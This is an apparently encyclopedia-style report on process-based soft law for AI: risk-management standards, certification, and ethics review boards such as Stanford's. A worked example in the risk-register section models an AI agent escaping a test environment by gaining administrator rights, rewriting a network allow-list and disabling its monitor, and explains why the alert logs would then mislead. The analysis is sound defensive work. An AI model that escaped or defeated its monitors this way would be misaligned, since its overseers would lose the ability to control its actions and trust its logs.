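# Process-based soft law for AI development: engineering standards, ethics review and oversight of research labs

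## What process-based soft law is

Process-based soft law governs artificial intelligence (AI) through the working practices of the organisations that build it. It sets expectations, which governments do not directly enforce, for how developers should design, test, review and supervise their systems. Examples include engineering standards for managing risk, committees that examine research projects before they start, and company rules that let the board of directors stop the release of a model. Companies, professional societies, standards bodies and governments have all written such rules.

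### Soft law and hard law

Hard law is law that the state can enforce: statutes, regulations and court judgments. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes its two usual forms as laws that legislatures pass and regulations or policies that the executive branch adopts. *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Marchant, 2019) defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations which government cannot directly enforce. Marchant includes private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines, best practices, statements of principle and certification programmes.

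The word "directly" matters in that definition because courts, insurers and research funders can all penalize organizations for ignoring a voluntary standard. Governments also write soft law. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance in January 2023.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as soft law. Rochel (2022), in *Learning from the Ethics of AI*, sorted 41 sets of AI ethics guidelines and concluded that how many count as soft law depends on one's theory of international law. Marchant's definition, used here, avoids that dispute because it depends on who can enforce a rule, not on how "legal" the rule is.

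### Where the term comes from

Marchant uses the phrase "process soft law" in only one sentence of his paper, and attributes it to himself and the ethicist Wendell Wallach. He gives two examples but no definition. The first is coding machine ethics into AI systems, which means building a system so that norms and ethical considerations affect its choices. The second is creating oversight systems within a corporate board of directors. He later suggests that a company could do this by having a committee of its directors, or a free-standing ethics committee, make sure that the company complies with the codes it has adopted.

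Machine ethics and board oversight are rather different, but both act inside the developer while decisions are still open. Machine ethics is, strictly speaking, a property of the product, and the process is the engineering work that puts it there. Board oversight affects who can question the people making the product, without changing the product itself.

Wallach and Marchant (2018), in *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, had already listed many more such practices as soft governance, though without the word "process". The list included laboratory procedures, testing standards, third-party inspection, corporate AI ethics officers and ethics review boards. Wallach and Marchant also suggested putting ethicists and social theorists on design teams. This report follows that longer list, using the term to cover engineering practice, the review of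 research and products, and the oversight of laboratories by people inside and outside them.

### Process rules and outcome rules

A process rule sets out steps to follow, while an outcome rule sets a result to reach or avoid and leaves the means open. Schiff (2026) makes the same distinction between standards in *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations*, and adds that many standards mix the two.

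New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, addresses biased hiring software with a process rule. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) gives an outcome rule for the same hazard, a prohibition on hiring practices that have an unjustifiable disparate impact on protected groups. A practice has such an impact if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason, whatever the employer intended.

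Suppose an employer commissions the required audit on time, but its tool ranks women below equally qualified men. The employer has met the process rule and broken the outcome rule. The reverse is true of an employer that has a fair tool but never commissions an audit.

Schiff writes that outcome rules leave room for invention, but that auditors may struggle to check them, companies can game the measure, and organisations may not know how to comply. Process rules are easier to verify, but they can become a box-ticking exercise.

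An outcome rule also needs a way to measure the outcome, and for much AI risk none exists. Hadfield and Clark compare AI with medicines and cars, where regulators use long experience and established tests to predict harm. They argue that predicting and constraining an AI system's behaviour takes experience that nobody has yet gained and methods that largely remain to be invented. This is probably the best reason to start with process, because a regulator who cannot say what level of a danger is acceptable, or how to detect it, can still ask who looked for it and what they did next.

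Both hiring rules are things a government would enforce, so the line between process and outcome is not the line between soft and hard law. The two distinctions cross:

| | Process rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|
| Soft law | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | The "failure transparency" principle from the 2017 Asilomar conference of AI researchers: if a system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why |
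| Hard law | New York City's Local Law 144 | A ban on hiring practices with an unjustifiable disparate impact |

### The binding relative

Local Law 144 prescribes one procedure, while a more ambitious kind of process law makes each firm write its own. *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Coglianese and Lazer, named this approach. It requires a firm to assess its own risks, plan how to manage them and follow the plan. The public goal is fixed, but the firm chooses the method. Coglianese and Lazer contrasted it with technology-based rules, which prescribe particular equipment or techniques, and performance-based rules, which prescribe results. Their cases came from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection.

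The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, applies the idea to AI. It requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to have a risk-management system, keep documentation and run a quality management system. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) defend the approach for AI in general and call fixed regulatory guardrails unrealistic. According to *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), the Society for Risk Analysis' press release on the paper, their reason is that AI is too varied for prescriptive rules.

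Coglianese and Lazer concluded that process-based law ties public and private bodies together far more closely than other regulation does, because officials need to intervene at several stages of production and because "good management" is ambiguous. Soft law has the same ambiguity but no official to resolve it. When a company's own staff decide what counts as an adequate risk assessment, no one outside the company has the authority to overrule them.

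Process-based soft law and its binding counterpart can look much alike in day-to-day work. Hadfield and Clark observe that nearly all Western AI regulation so far, mandatory or voluntary, amounts to asking firms to evaluate their risks and plan for them, and they call all of it management-based. Keeping that name for the binding version, as Coglianese and Lazer's definition suggests, makes it easier to see what changes when a process becomes law. Engineers may follow the same process as before, but they can now be punished if they stop.

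### Why its proponents turned to soft law

Marchant called soft law a "second-best" approach, but argued for it because he thought traditional regulation could not cope with AI.

His central reason is the pacing problem, the gap between how fast a technology develops and how fast governments can make rules for it. Wallach and Marchant thought the gap was widening because AI was accelerating while legislatures, regulators and courts were slowing down. A committee can amend a code of conduct in less time than it took to pass the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021 and which became law in 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, in November 2022.

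The same AI techniques are also used in many industries, each with its own regulator, and some concerns about AI fall outside every regulator's remit. Marchant's examples of such concerns are technological unemployment, relationships between humans and machines, biased algorithms and existential risk from future superintelligent systems. Unlike an agency, which can act only within the powers a legislature has given it, a professional society can write a guideline on any subject, and that guideline can apply in every country.

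It was also hard to settle binding rules in advance because nobody could say with confidence what AI's risks and benefits would be or where the technology was heading. Soft law allows several approaches to run side by side, and lessons from them can inform later statutes. Marchant added a political reason: governments competing over a new technology do not want to be the ones that slow it down.

In 2019, Marchant thought it "safe to say" that there would be no comprehensive traditional regulation of AI for some time. The EU passed its AI Act five years later. His prediction was more accurate for the United States. Faveri and colleagues reported in late 2025 that no federal law or regulation there applied to systems such as large language models.

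Soft law also has a pacing problem. Standards bodies work by consensus, and Schiff counts their slow revision cycles among the main obstacles to governing AI through standards. The EU began writing technical standards to support its AI Act in May 2023. More than three years later, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that no such standard yet existed for general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The argument from speed therefore favours a company's internal rules much more than formal standards, because managers can rewrite internal rules in an afternoon, though they can drop them just as quickly.

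### The weaknesses Marchant concedes

The lack of direct enforcement is, in Marchant's phrase, the "Achilles' heel" of soft law. Most of its other faults follow from it.

He writes that the "good guys" comply with soft law and the "bad guys" do not. How much this matters depends on the hazard. If nine employers in ten audit their hiring tools, most applicants are better off. But if the danger is a single model capable of great harm, one developer that stays out may be enough to cause that harm.

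The language is often vague. Another Asilomar principle describes the designers of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a designer had failed to be one. Marchant thinks some vagueness is inevitable because AI has so many uses and its future is so uncertain.

Some organisations use soft law to make it look as if they are dealing with a problem when they are not. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on the subject, similarly complains that organisations have often cited their internal guidance as a reason why they need no binding law. Marchant adds that even sincere soft law does not reassure the public as government regulation does.

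Process rules are less vague than principles, because an outsider can ask whether a review took place, who sat on it and what it decided. But they also make whitewashing easier, because a developer can hold every scheduled meeting, produce the paperwork and still release the product unchanged.

### How much of it there is

Marchant and his Arizona State University colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez conducted what was then the largest survey of AI soft law. They found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019, about 90% of them in the last three years. In *How soft law is used in AI governance*, published by Brookings, they report that the public sector created 36% of the programmes.

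Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. Even that figure slightly overstates how many were enforced or implemented, since a programme can name a mechanism without using it.

Most of the programmes were statements of what ought to happen. *Soft law 2.0*, an article on the same database, lists 344 recommendations or strategies and 158 sets of principles, together 79% of the total. The types most likely to prescribe a way of working number 99, or about 16%: 60 standards, 23 professional guidelines or codes of conduct, and 16 certification or voluntary programmes. This is a rough guide, because a recommendation can also describe a procedure. The enforcement mechanisms in the database are mostly processes, such as staff training, internal procedures, oversight committees and third-party verification, so the 30% figure is also a fair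 estimate of how often a programme came with any process attached.

Later counts measure different things. Faveri and colleagues cite a 2024 dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards from four international bodies, which suggests that the procedural part of the field has grown a good deal, though the earlier survey used different definitions. Schwab and colleagues examined rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer, and found 101 instruments as of July 2026. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. That study leaves out the United States, China and all voluntary commitments by industry, so it would exclude the 2026 White House accord, a voluntary US agreement that six companies signed in September. Binding rules are rarer still between states. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the only binding instrument among the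 international ones listed in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have some provision for assessing the large-scale risks of general-purpose AI. Fewer than a quarter of those provisions require anyone to share the result with a named authority, so the assessment usually stays with the organisation that wrote it.

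### Two questions

None of these counts measures whether soft law works. Writing about their proposal for a body to coordinate AI governance, Wallach and Marchant said that an agile process is "only worth pursuing if it effectively leads to significant outcomes." For process-based soft law, that test consists of two questions.

Checking whether developers follow the process requires access to records and people, to find out whether the review happened before the release and whether anyone acted on what it found. Records alone can't show whether following the process reduces harm, because a company can faithfully carry out a useless procedure. That question requires comparing what happens with and without the process, and for rare or unprecedented harms there may be very little to compare.

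## Choosing and applying an engineering standard

A developer seldom has to invent its own process, because standards bodies and governments have already written many. But Faveri and colleagues report that firms are unsure which standards and frameworks to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance.

Three documents roughly show the range. ISO/IEC 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers how an organisation manages its AI work as a whole. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers how an organisation finds and handles risks. IEEE 7000, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, covers how a design team turns what people value into requirements that it can build and test. All three are voluntary, and none sets a limit on how much harm a system may cause.

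### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published the first edition of ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, duties and checks through which an organisation runs its AI work. Its scope covers any organisation that provides or uses AI products, whatever its size.

*What Are the ISO 42001 Requirements?* (Sajewski, 2024) lists seven clauses of requirements: context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An organisation first decides which of its activities the system will cover. Its leaders then adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Planning comes next and contains most of the substance. The organisation sets its own risk criteria, assesses its risks against them, decides how to treat each one, and assesses how its AI systems could affect people. The later clauses cover the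 staff and documents the plan needs, the daily work, checks on whether the plan is working, and the correction of faults.

The organisation can draw on 38 reference controls in an annex to treat its risks. The largest group concerns the life cycle of an AI system, according to The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a summary for compliance staff. RiskProfs, a compliance website, explains that an organisation selects the controls that apply to it, justifies leaving out the others and records both decisions in a "Statement of Applicability".

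### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is free to download. Its core, set out in *AI RMF Core* (2023), has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An online index, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, lists 19 categories and 72 subcategories under them.

Governing applies throughout mapping, measuring and managing. The organisation writes its risk policies, trains the people responsible, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and makes executives answerable for decisions about risk. To map a system, staff record its purpose, expected users and limits, and the likelihood and size of each effect it could have. They should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. To measure, they test the system before release and regularly afterwards, starting with the most significant risks, and record any risks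 they cannot measure. People who did not build the system should take part in measuring. To manage, staff use the results to respond to risks and continue to monitor them.

Almost all of the subcategories are steps, although NIST describes them as outcomes. One is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Another comes closer to an outcome rule because it requires that the risk remaining in a system not exceed the organisation's tolerance, but the organisation sets that tolerance itself.

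NIST also states that the list is not a checklist and that users may choose which subcategories to apply. This makes the framework easy to adopt but hard to check, since two companies can both truthfully say they use it even if their practices have little in common.

Version 1.0 is still in use, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note now at the top of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). One category under "govern" concerns workforce diversity, so the revision will probably change more than wording. NIST has also added to the framework without reissuing it. The project's home page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists a generative AI profile from July 2024 and an April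 2026 concept note for a critical infrastructure profile.

### IEEE 7000

IEEE approved this standard in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. ISO and IEC adopted the same text in November 2022 under the number 24748-7000. The standard applies to systems of any kind, not only AI. IEEE reviews its standards at least every ten years, so the text could remain unchanged until 2031.

The process in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) begins while the system is still an idea. The team describes how people will use the system, asks selected stakeholders which ethical values it affects, and ranks those values. Engineers then turn the values into requirements, incorporate these into the design, and keep a written record linking each value to the parts of the system that support it.

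In an invented example, a team is building software that screens applications for rented flats. Applicants tell the team that they want to be able to contest a refusal. The team writes a requirement that every refusal must come with its main reasons and that a person must answer any appeal within five days. One engineer designs a log of reasons to meet the requirement, and another writes a test for the log. A reviewer can trace the applicants' value through the requirement and the design to the test, or work back from the test to the value. If a value leads to no part of the design, the team has dropped it.

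ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) state in the catalogue entry that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. A team may learn that applicants care about fairness but still have to decide which of several conflicting statistical measures of fairness to use. The team also chooses the stakeholders, and the trace will not show whether it left out a group.

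### The European standards

A joint committee of two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. According to a fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the committee has published 18 documents and has 35 in development. Two of these documents directly concern a developer's process.

EN 18286 covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as mainly for organisations that put high-risk AI systems on the market. The approval stage closed on 11 June 2026, and the catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 4 August as the publication date. Sources differ on whether it is a harmonised standard under the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists it as one, in force from 14 October 2026, while the catalogue entry marked it "Not Harmonized"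 in the summer. The European Commission makes the decision. Its *General FAQ* explains that it reviews each published standard before listing it in the EU's Official Journal, and that the listing gives the standard its legal effect.

The second, prEN 18228, covers risk management. It is still a draft, and CEN sent it to its members for comment in May 2026. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), follows the pattern of product safety rules. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, tests the system, applies controls, verifies them, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must set objective criteria for that judgement, but the draft does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

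The draft also concerns harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes managing the risks that organisations themselves face. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", which leaves the organisation more room to rank a lawsuit above an injury in its risk register. The standard's impact assessment corrects for this only if somebody acts on the results.

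To publish standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a standard that passes its comment stage can skip the formal vote. The committee will address any comments in the next version, so the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

### What speaks for each

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | IEEE 7000 |
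|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | First edition, 2023 | Version 1.0, 2023, under revision | 2021 text, which ISO and IEC adopted in 2022 |
| Main product | A management system | A record of risks and responses | A trace from values to design |
| Outside proof | Certificate | None built in | A trace that a reviewer can follow |
| Cost | The text, staff time and auditors' fees | Staff time | The text and staff time |
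| How specific | 38 optional controls | 72 optional subcategories | Detailed on method, silent on algorithms |

A company whose customers want proof of compliance will probably choose ISO/IEC 42001, because an outside body can certify the company against it. A small team can start with the NIST framework for free and adopt only part of it. IEEE 7000 is much more useful to a product team that is still designing its system than to one whose system is already running.

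The price of a standard's text is a minor cost for a large laboratory, but it can deter an outsider who wants to check a company's claims. One reseller offers the 86-page *Systems and software engineering* (IEEE/ISO/IEC, 2022) from $109. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour et al., 2023), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended that professional organisations set up funds to pay for access to AI standards.

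All three documents are rather general because, as Narayanan and colleagues point out, a standard tied to one AI architecture may not stay useful for long. General wording lasts longer, but it leaves each developer to work out what a control means for its own system.

None of the three fits frontier models well. IEEE 7000 starts from a description of how people will use the system, and the NIST framework and the European draft both start from its intended purpose. Unlike a hiring tool, which has an intended purpose, a frontier model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer will learn about only after release. Some of its worst hazards also arise in the laboratory, before anyone uses it. NIST's generative AI profile adds twelve risks, including information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but does not list an agent breaking out of its test environment.

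In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), addressed that hazard in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the agencies' current term for AI.) The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They include limiting an agent's network access to a list of approved destinations and building a way to shut it down quickly, and they are far more concrete than anything in the three general documents. A frontier developer could combine these documents. It could use ISO/IEC 42001 as its overall framework, check for gaps with NIST's subcategories, and take its actual controls for agents from the October practices.

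### One hazard, from register to evidence

Whichever document a developer picks, much of the work ends up in a risk register, which lists each risk, its owner, its likelihood and severity, the controls against it and the risk that remains. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a NIST draft, explains how these registers feed a single risk profile for the whole enterprise, so that senior leaders see the risks engineers have found. A wrong number in a register therefore ends up in the enterprise profile too.

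This example works through one entry with invented numbers. A laboratory runs an AI agent on test tasks inside a closed environment, and the agent tries to leave in one run out of 2,000. The laboratory does 100,000 runs a month, so it should expect 50 attempts a month.

The first control is a network gateway that blocks any connection not on an approved list. It stops 90% of attempts, which leaves 5 a month. The second is a monitor, a program that reads the agent's commands and halts the run if it sees an attempt to get out. In tests on its own, the monitor catches 80% of attempts. If it does equally well on the 5 that get past the gateway, it stops 4 of them and 1 escape remains:

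100,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1

The last factor should be the share of attempts that the monitor misses among those the gateway has already missed, but the laboratory has measured the share it misses among all attempts. These shares are equal only if the two controls fail independently. Suppose both run on the same machine, and an agent that gains administrator rights there can rewrite the approved list and switch off the monitor. Then every attempt that gets past the gateway also gets past the monitor, so the last factor becomes 1 and 5 escapes remain.

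Testing each control separately would not reveal the difference. Here are the same 50 attempts in both cases, counting what each control would have done by itself:

| Invented monthly figures | Fail independently | Fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Both controls would stop it | 36 | 40 |
| Only the gateway would stop it | 9 | 5 |
| Only the monitor would stop it | 4 | 0 |
| Neither stops it | 1 | 5 |
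| Gateway's success rate | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Monitor's success rate | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The success rates are the same, but one laboratory has five times as many escapes as the other. If each laboratory's tolerance is 2 escapes a month, only the first meets NIST's subcategory on remaining risk.

The alert log is misleading here because the more dangerous laboratory records fewer alerts. When the controls fail independently, the monitor raises about 4 alerts a month for attempts that got past the gateway. When they fail together, it raises none, since it misses everything the gateway misses.

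A reviewer who wants to tell the two cases apart needs other records:

- **Joint test results.** Testers plant escape attempts in a sealed copy of the environment and set the gateway to record what it would block without blocking it, so that the monitor faces every attempt too. The results have to show what both controls did on each attempt, because totals for each control hide the overlap.
- **A log outside both controls.** An escape that both controls miss will show up only in a record that neither of them produces, such as traffic data on a separate machine with separate passwords, or a complaint from someone whose system the agent reached.
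- **A list of shared parts.** This shows which machines, accounts and software both controls depend on, and whether they have ever gone down at the same time.
- **Dated configurations.** The reviewer has to know that the controls in use are the ones that the testers tried.

With an outside log, one month can be enough to expose a monitor that misses everything the gateway misses. If the two controls were independent, the chance that the monitor would miss all 5 attempts is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 1 in 3,000. Partial overlap is harder to spot. A monitor that misses half of what passes the gateway will still catch at least 4 of the 5 attempts nearly 20% of the time, and so look independent. Planted attempts solve this by supplying more cases. Out of 100 that get past the gateway, an independent monitor should stop about 80 and the other about 50.

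There is good reason to suspect from the start that controls share weaknesses. Two controls may fail independently when the faults are accidental, but an agent trying to get out can search for a weakness they have in common. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They also advise testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them, validating the monitors, and preserving evidence after an incident.

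### What a certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is an outside auditor's statement that an organisation's management system met the standard's requirements, within a scope the organisation chose. An online guide, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, describes a three-year certification cycle with annual surveillance checks.

ISO and IEC define checking against a standard as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", as quoted by Narayanan and colleagues. The requirements here concern management, so the certificate does not show that any model is safe. An auditor can confirm that the laboratory in the example set a tolerance for escapes, assigned someone to the risk, chose controls and reviewed the results. If the laboratory had set its tolerance at 10 escapes a month, 5 would be within it, and the management system could still conform.

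Scope can matter even more. A company might certify the department that runs its customer service chatbot and leave out the one that trains its models. The certificate would be accurate, but a customer who saw only the logo could easily think it covered the whole company. Anyone relying on a certificate should read the scope statement and the Statement of Applicability, which together show which activities the auditor examined and which of the 38 controls the company left out. The dates matter too, because if the auditor visits once a year, a model released the week after a visit may get no outside scrutiny for most of a year.

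Certifiers may also differ in how strictly they read the same clause. Narayanan and colleagues recommended a study of how to designate accreditation bodies that would make sure certifiers apply AI standards consistently. They also wanted NIST to support testbeds for monitoring whether AI standards are effective, which certificates alone cannot show. IEEE warns in a notice at the front of IEEE 7000 that its standards "do not guarantee or ensure safety".

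### How the process fails in practice

The easiest way to weaken a process is to narrow what it covers. Chatham House, a London think tank, reviewed corporate AI assessments before the EU passed its AI Act and found that some covered only particular issues, such as bias and privacy. Risks can also be missed when a system changes hands, because the organisation that deploys it may have no way of receiving the developer's assessment. The laboratory in the example could leave its hazard out of the register just by defining the register as a list of *product* risks, because the escapes happen during testing, before there is a product.

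Another mistake is to write the documents after the decisions have been made. An engineer who fills in a risk assessment the week before an audit already knows what the team built, and will tend to list the risks that the design already handles. Chatham House found that it was often unclear what effect assessments had on a company's activities, and that many corporate reviews seemed to look only at product development, not at what happened after launch. A reviewer can look for an assessment that changed something, such as a rejected design or a postponed release, and compare its date with the date of the decision. IEEE 7000's trace helps, since a requirement ought to be older than the part of the design that meets it. But a team can also build a trace after the fact, so the dates should come from a system the team cannot edit.

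Finally, a company may install a control and never test it. The register correctly lists the monitor as in place, and readers assume that it works. Outside checks suggest that such assumptions are often wrong. Chatham House cites the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examined nine algorithms that the Dutch government was using and found that six did not meet its requirements on matters such as privacy, bias and governance. The sample is small, and these were government systems, not frontier models. According to the same review, British regulators complained that organisations did too little after audits found problems.

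The methods for testing frontier agents are still unfinished. In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss how organisations handle AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces the resulting report, which covers gaps in preparedness and response. It lists monitoring and evidence collection as areas for future work. A reviewer would need both to find out whether the laboratory has one escape a month or five.

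## Reviewing the ethics of research and products

Ethics review asks people who are not running a project to examine its likely harms, before the work starts or before its results are released. A risk register, by contrast, contains only what the project's own team thought of and chose to write down. AI developers, universities and conferences borrowed the idea of ethics review from two older systems, one for research on people and one for work with genetically modified organisms.

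### The two older systems

The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964 as a set of principles for medical research on people. Its current version requires an independent committee to approve a study before it begins. The declaration is soft law, but many governments have written similar requirements into hard law. In the US, the Belmont Report of 1979 named three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A federal regulation called the Common Rule turns these principles into duties, and committees called institutional review boards apply it. According to Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, these boards can approve a project, reject it or require changes.

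Biosafety committees trace back to 1974, when a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where AI researchers would draw up their own principles in 2017, and agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. An institution that takes NIH money for such research must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members. Some low-risk experiments need no review, others need only a notice to the committee when they start, and the most worrying need approval from both the committee and NIH.

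Human-subject boards review the risks to people taking part in research, while biosafety committees review what could escape from the laboratory. Biosafety review looks closer to the worries about frontier AI. Sorting projects by risk, as biologists did, also saves reviewers' time, which matters if a laboratory starts hundreds of projects a year. But biologists could sort their experiments because they knew a fair amount about the organisms involved and how to contain them. AI developers have no equally settled scale of danger, and once they publish a model, anyone can copy it.

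### Why most AI research escapes both

Human-subject boards review research about people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that boards such as Stanford's do not count research on algorithms as human-subject research. On this reading, a team that trains a language model on text that millions of people wrote has no human subjects.

Under US rules, even when a project has participants, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". If a team tests a stress sensor on twenty office workers, the board will check that the workers gave proper consent and that the team protects their data. It will not consider what happens when employers buy the sensor to watch their staff, because those staff are not in the study.

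That limit has some merit. Long-range effects are hard to predict, and a board with a wider remit could block a study because its members disliked what its findings might lead to. But for much AI research the long-range effects are the main concern, and the limit leaves nobody responsible for them.

Biosafety committees don't fill the gap because they oversee work with biological material, not software. Even where a human-subject board would be the right body, some researchers have no access to one. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) explains that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, did not require board approval that year because access to boards differs so much between countries. In its current handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors whose work involves participants to follow their institution's procedure, or to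 arrange an informal equivalent if the institution has none.

### Choices in designing a review

An ethics review for AI can examine every project of a certain kind, or only those that somebody flags as worrying. Flagging takes little effort, but it depends on someone noticing the problem. Bernstein and colleagues make the related objection that voluntary checklists reach only the researchers who already care. The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme combined the two approaches. Every applicant in line for funding filled in an ethics self-assessment, and in most cases at least two outside experts then screened the proposal, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Serious or complex cases went on to a fuller assessment.

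If an ethics review happens early in a project, the team can still change its data and methods fairly easily, but nobody knows exactly what the system will do. Just before publication or release, reviewers have much better evidence, but the team can change far less. A product probably needs both reviews, since a model that seemed harmless at the design stage may surprise its developers in testing.

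*Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends that review panels include scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics. Stanford's panel for AI research has drawn professors from fields including anthropology, medicine, philosophy and computer science, but it had no community members in its first year, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation. Company insiders know the technology better than most outsiders, but they may need the goodwill of the manager whose project they are reviewing.

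Researchers will take a panel seriously if it can refuse their projects, but they will also have more reason to play down the risks than they would with a purely advisory panel. Publishing reviews lets outsiders judge the reviewers and learn from them, but Luccioni and colleagues worried that it could draw unhelpful public comment into the process.

| | US human-subject board | Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | NeurIPS ethics review, 2026 |
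|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Research on human subjects | An application to a participating grant programme | Mainly a flag from a paper's reviewers |
| Timing | Before data collection | Before the release of funds | After the authors submit the paper |
| Reviewers | Mostly staff of the institution | Professors from several disciplines | Volunteer ethics reviewers |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Advises the funder | Advises the programme committee |
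| Publication | Usually none | Overall results and anonymised cases | Reviews of accepted papers, if the authors choose |

### Stanford's condition on grants

Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to cover the harms to society that human-subject boards leave out. The organisers had no general authority over AI research, so they attached the review to something researchers wanted. An AI institute at the university agreed to hold back grant money until an applicant had completed it. (Outside funders and journals can apply similar pressure.)

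Applicants send a short statement of their project's risks to society with their proposal. The institute first picks, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund, then passes them to the panel. At least two panellists read each one, write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. All applicants receive the comments, and some have to reply before the panel will recommend their project. The institute makes the final decision.

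Early on, researchers would name a risk in their statement and then argue that it was unlikely, which did nothing to reduce it. The organisers therefore added a second part to the statement, in which researchers give a general principle for dealing with the risk and show how their design applies it.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It requested responses to its comments on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. These totals alone don't show whether the panel had each problem fixed before approving a proposal or approved proposals regardless of their problems.

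The individual cases help a little. One team wanted to build AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present, which constrains the design. The panel also saw that a tutor trained to keep students engaged might focus on those who were easiest to keep engaged, at the expense of students likely to drop out. The team responded by promising to work with experts in educational equity, which leaves most of the work for later.

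Another case involved a sensor to detect stress at work. The researchers had mentioned oppressive employers as a risk but proposed no specific protection. After a meeting and a written exchange, they agreed to explain the system's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this. The explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer who bought a commercial version with those features removed.

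Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and 23 replied. Of these, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. If the review influenced none of the twelve who did not reply, the share falls to about 38%, which is still respectable for a process that starts with about a page of writing. A more serious weakness is that the survey relied on researchers' impressions and had no comparison group. Some participants had applied because of the review, so they may already have been more interested in ethics than their colleagues.

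Stanford HAI (2024), which awards the grants, told the US National Science Foundation that its ethics review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds. The most common risk was bias, which came up in 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse at 61%. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due in August 2026, still requires a one-page ethics statement and lists the review's recommendation among its selection criteria.

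### NeurIPS and the impact statement

In 2020, NeurIPS tried a much larger experiment at the other end of the research process, requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers.

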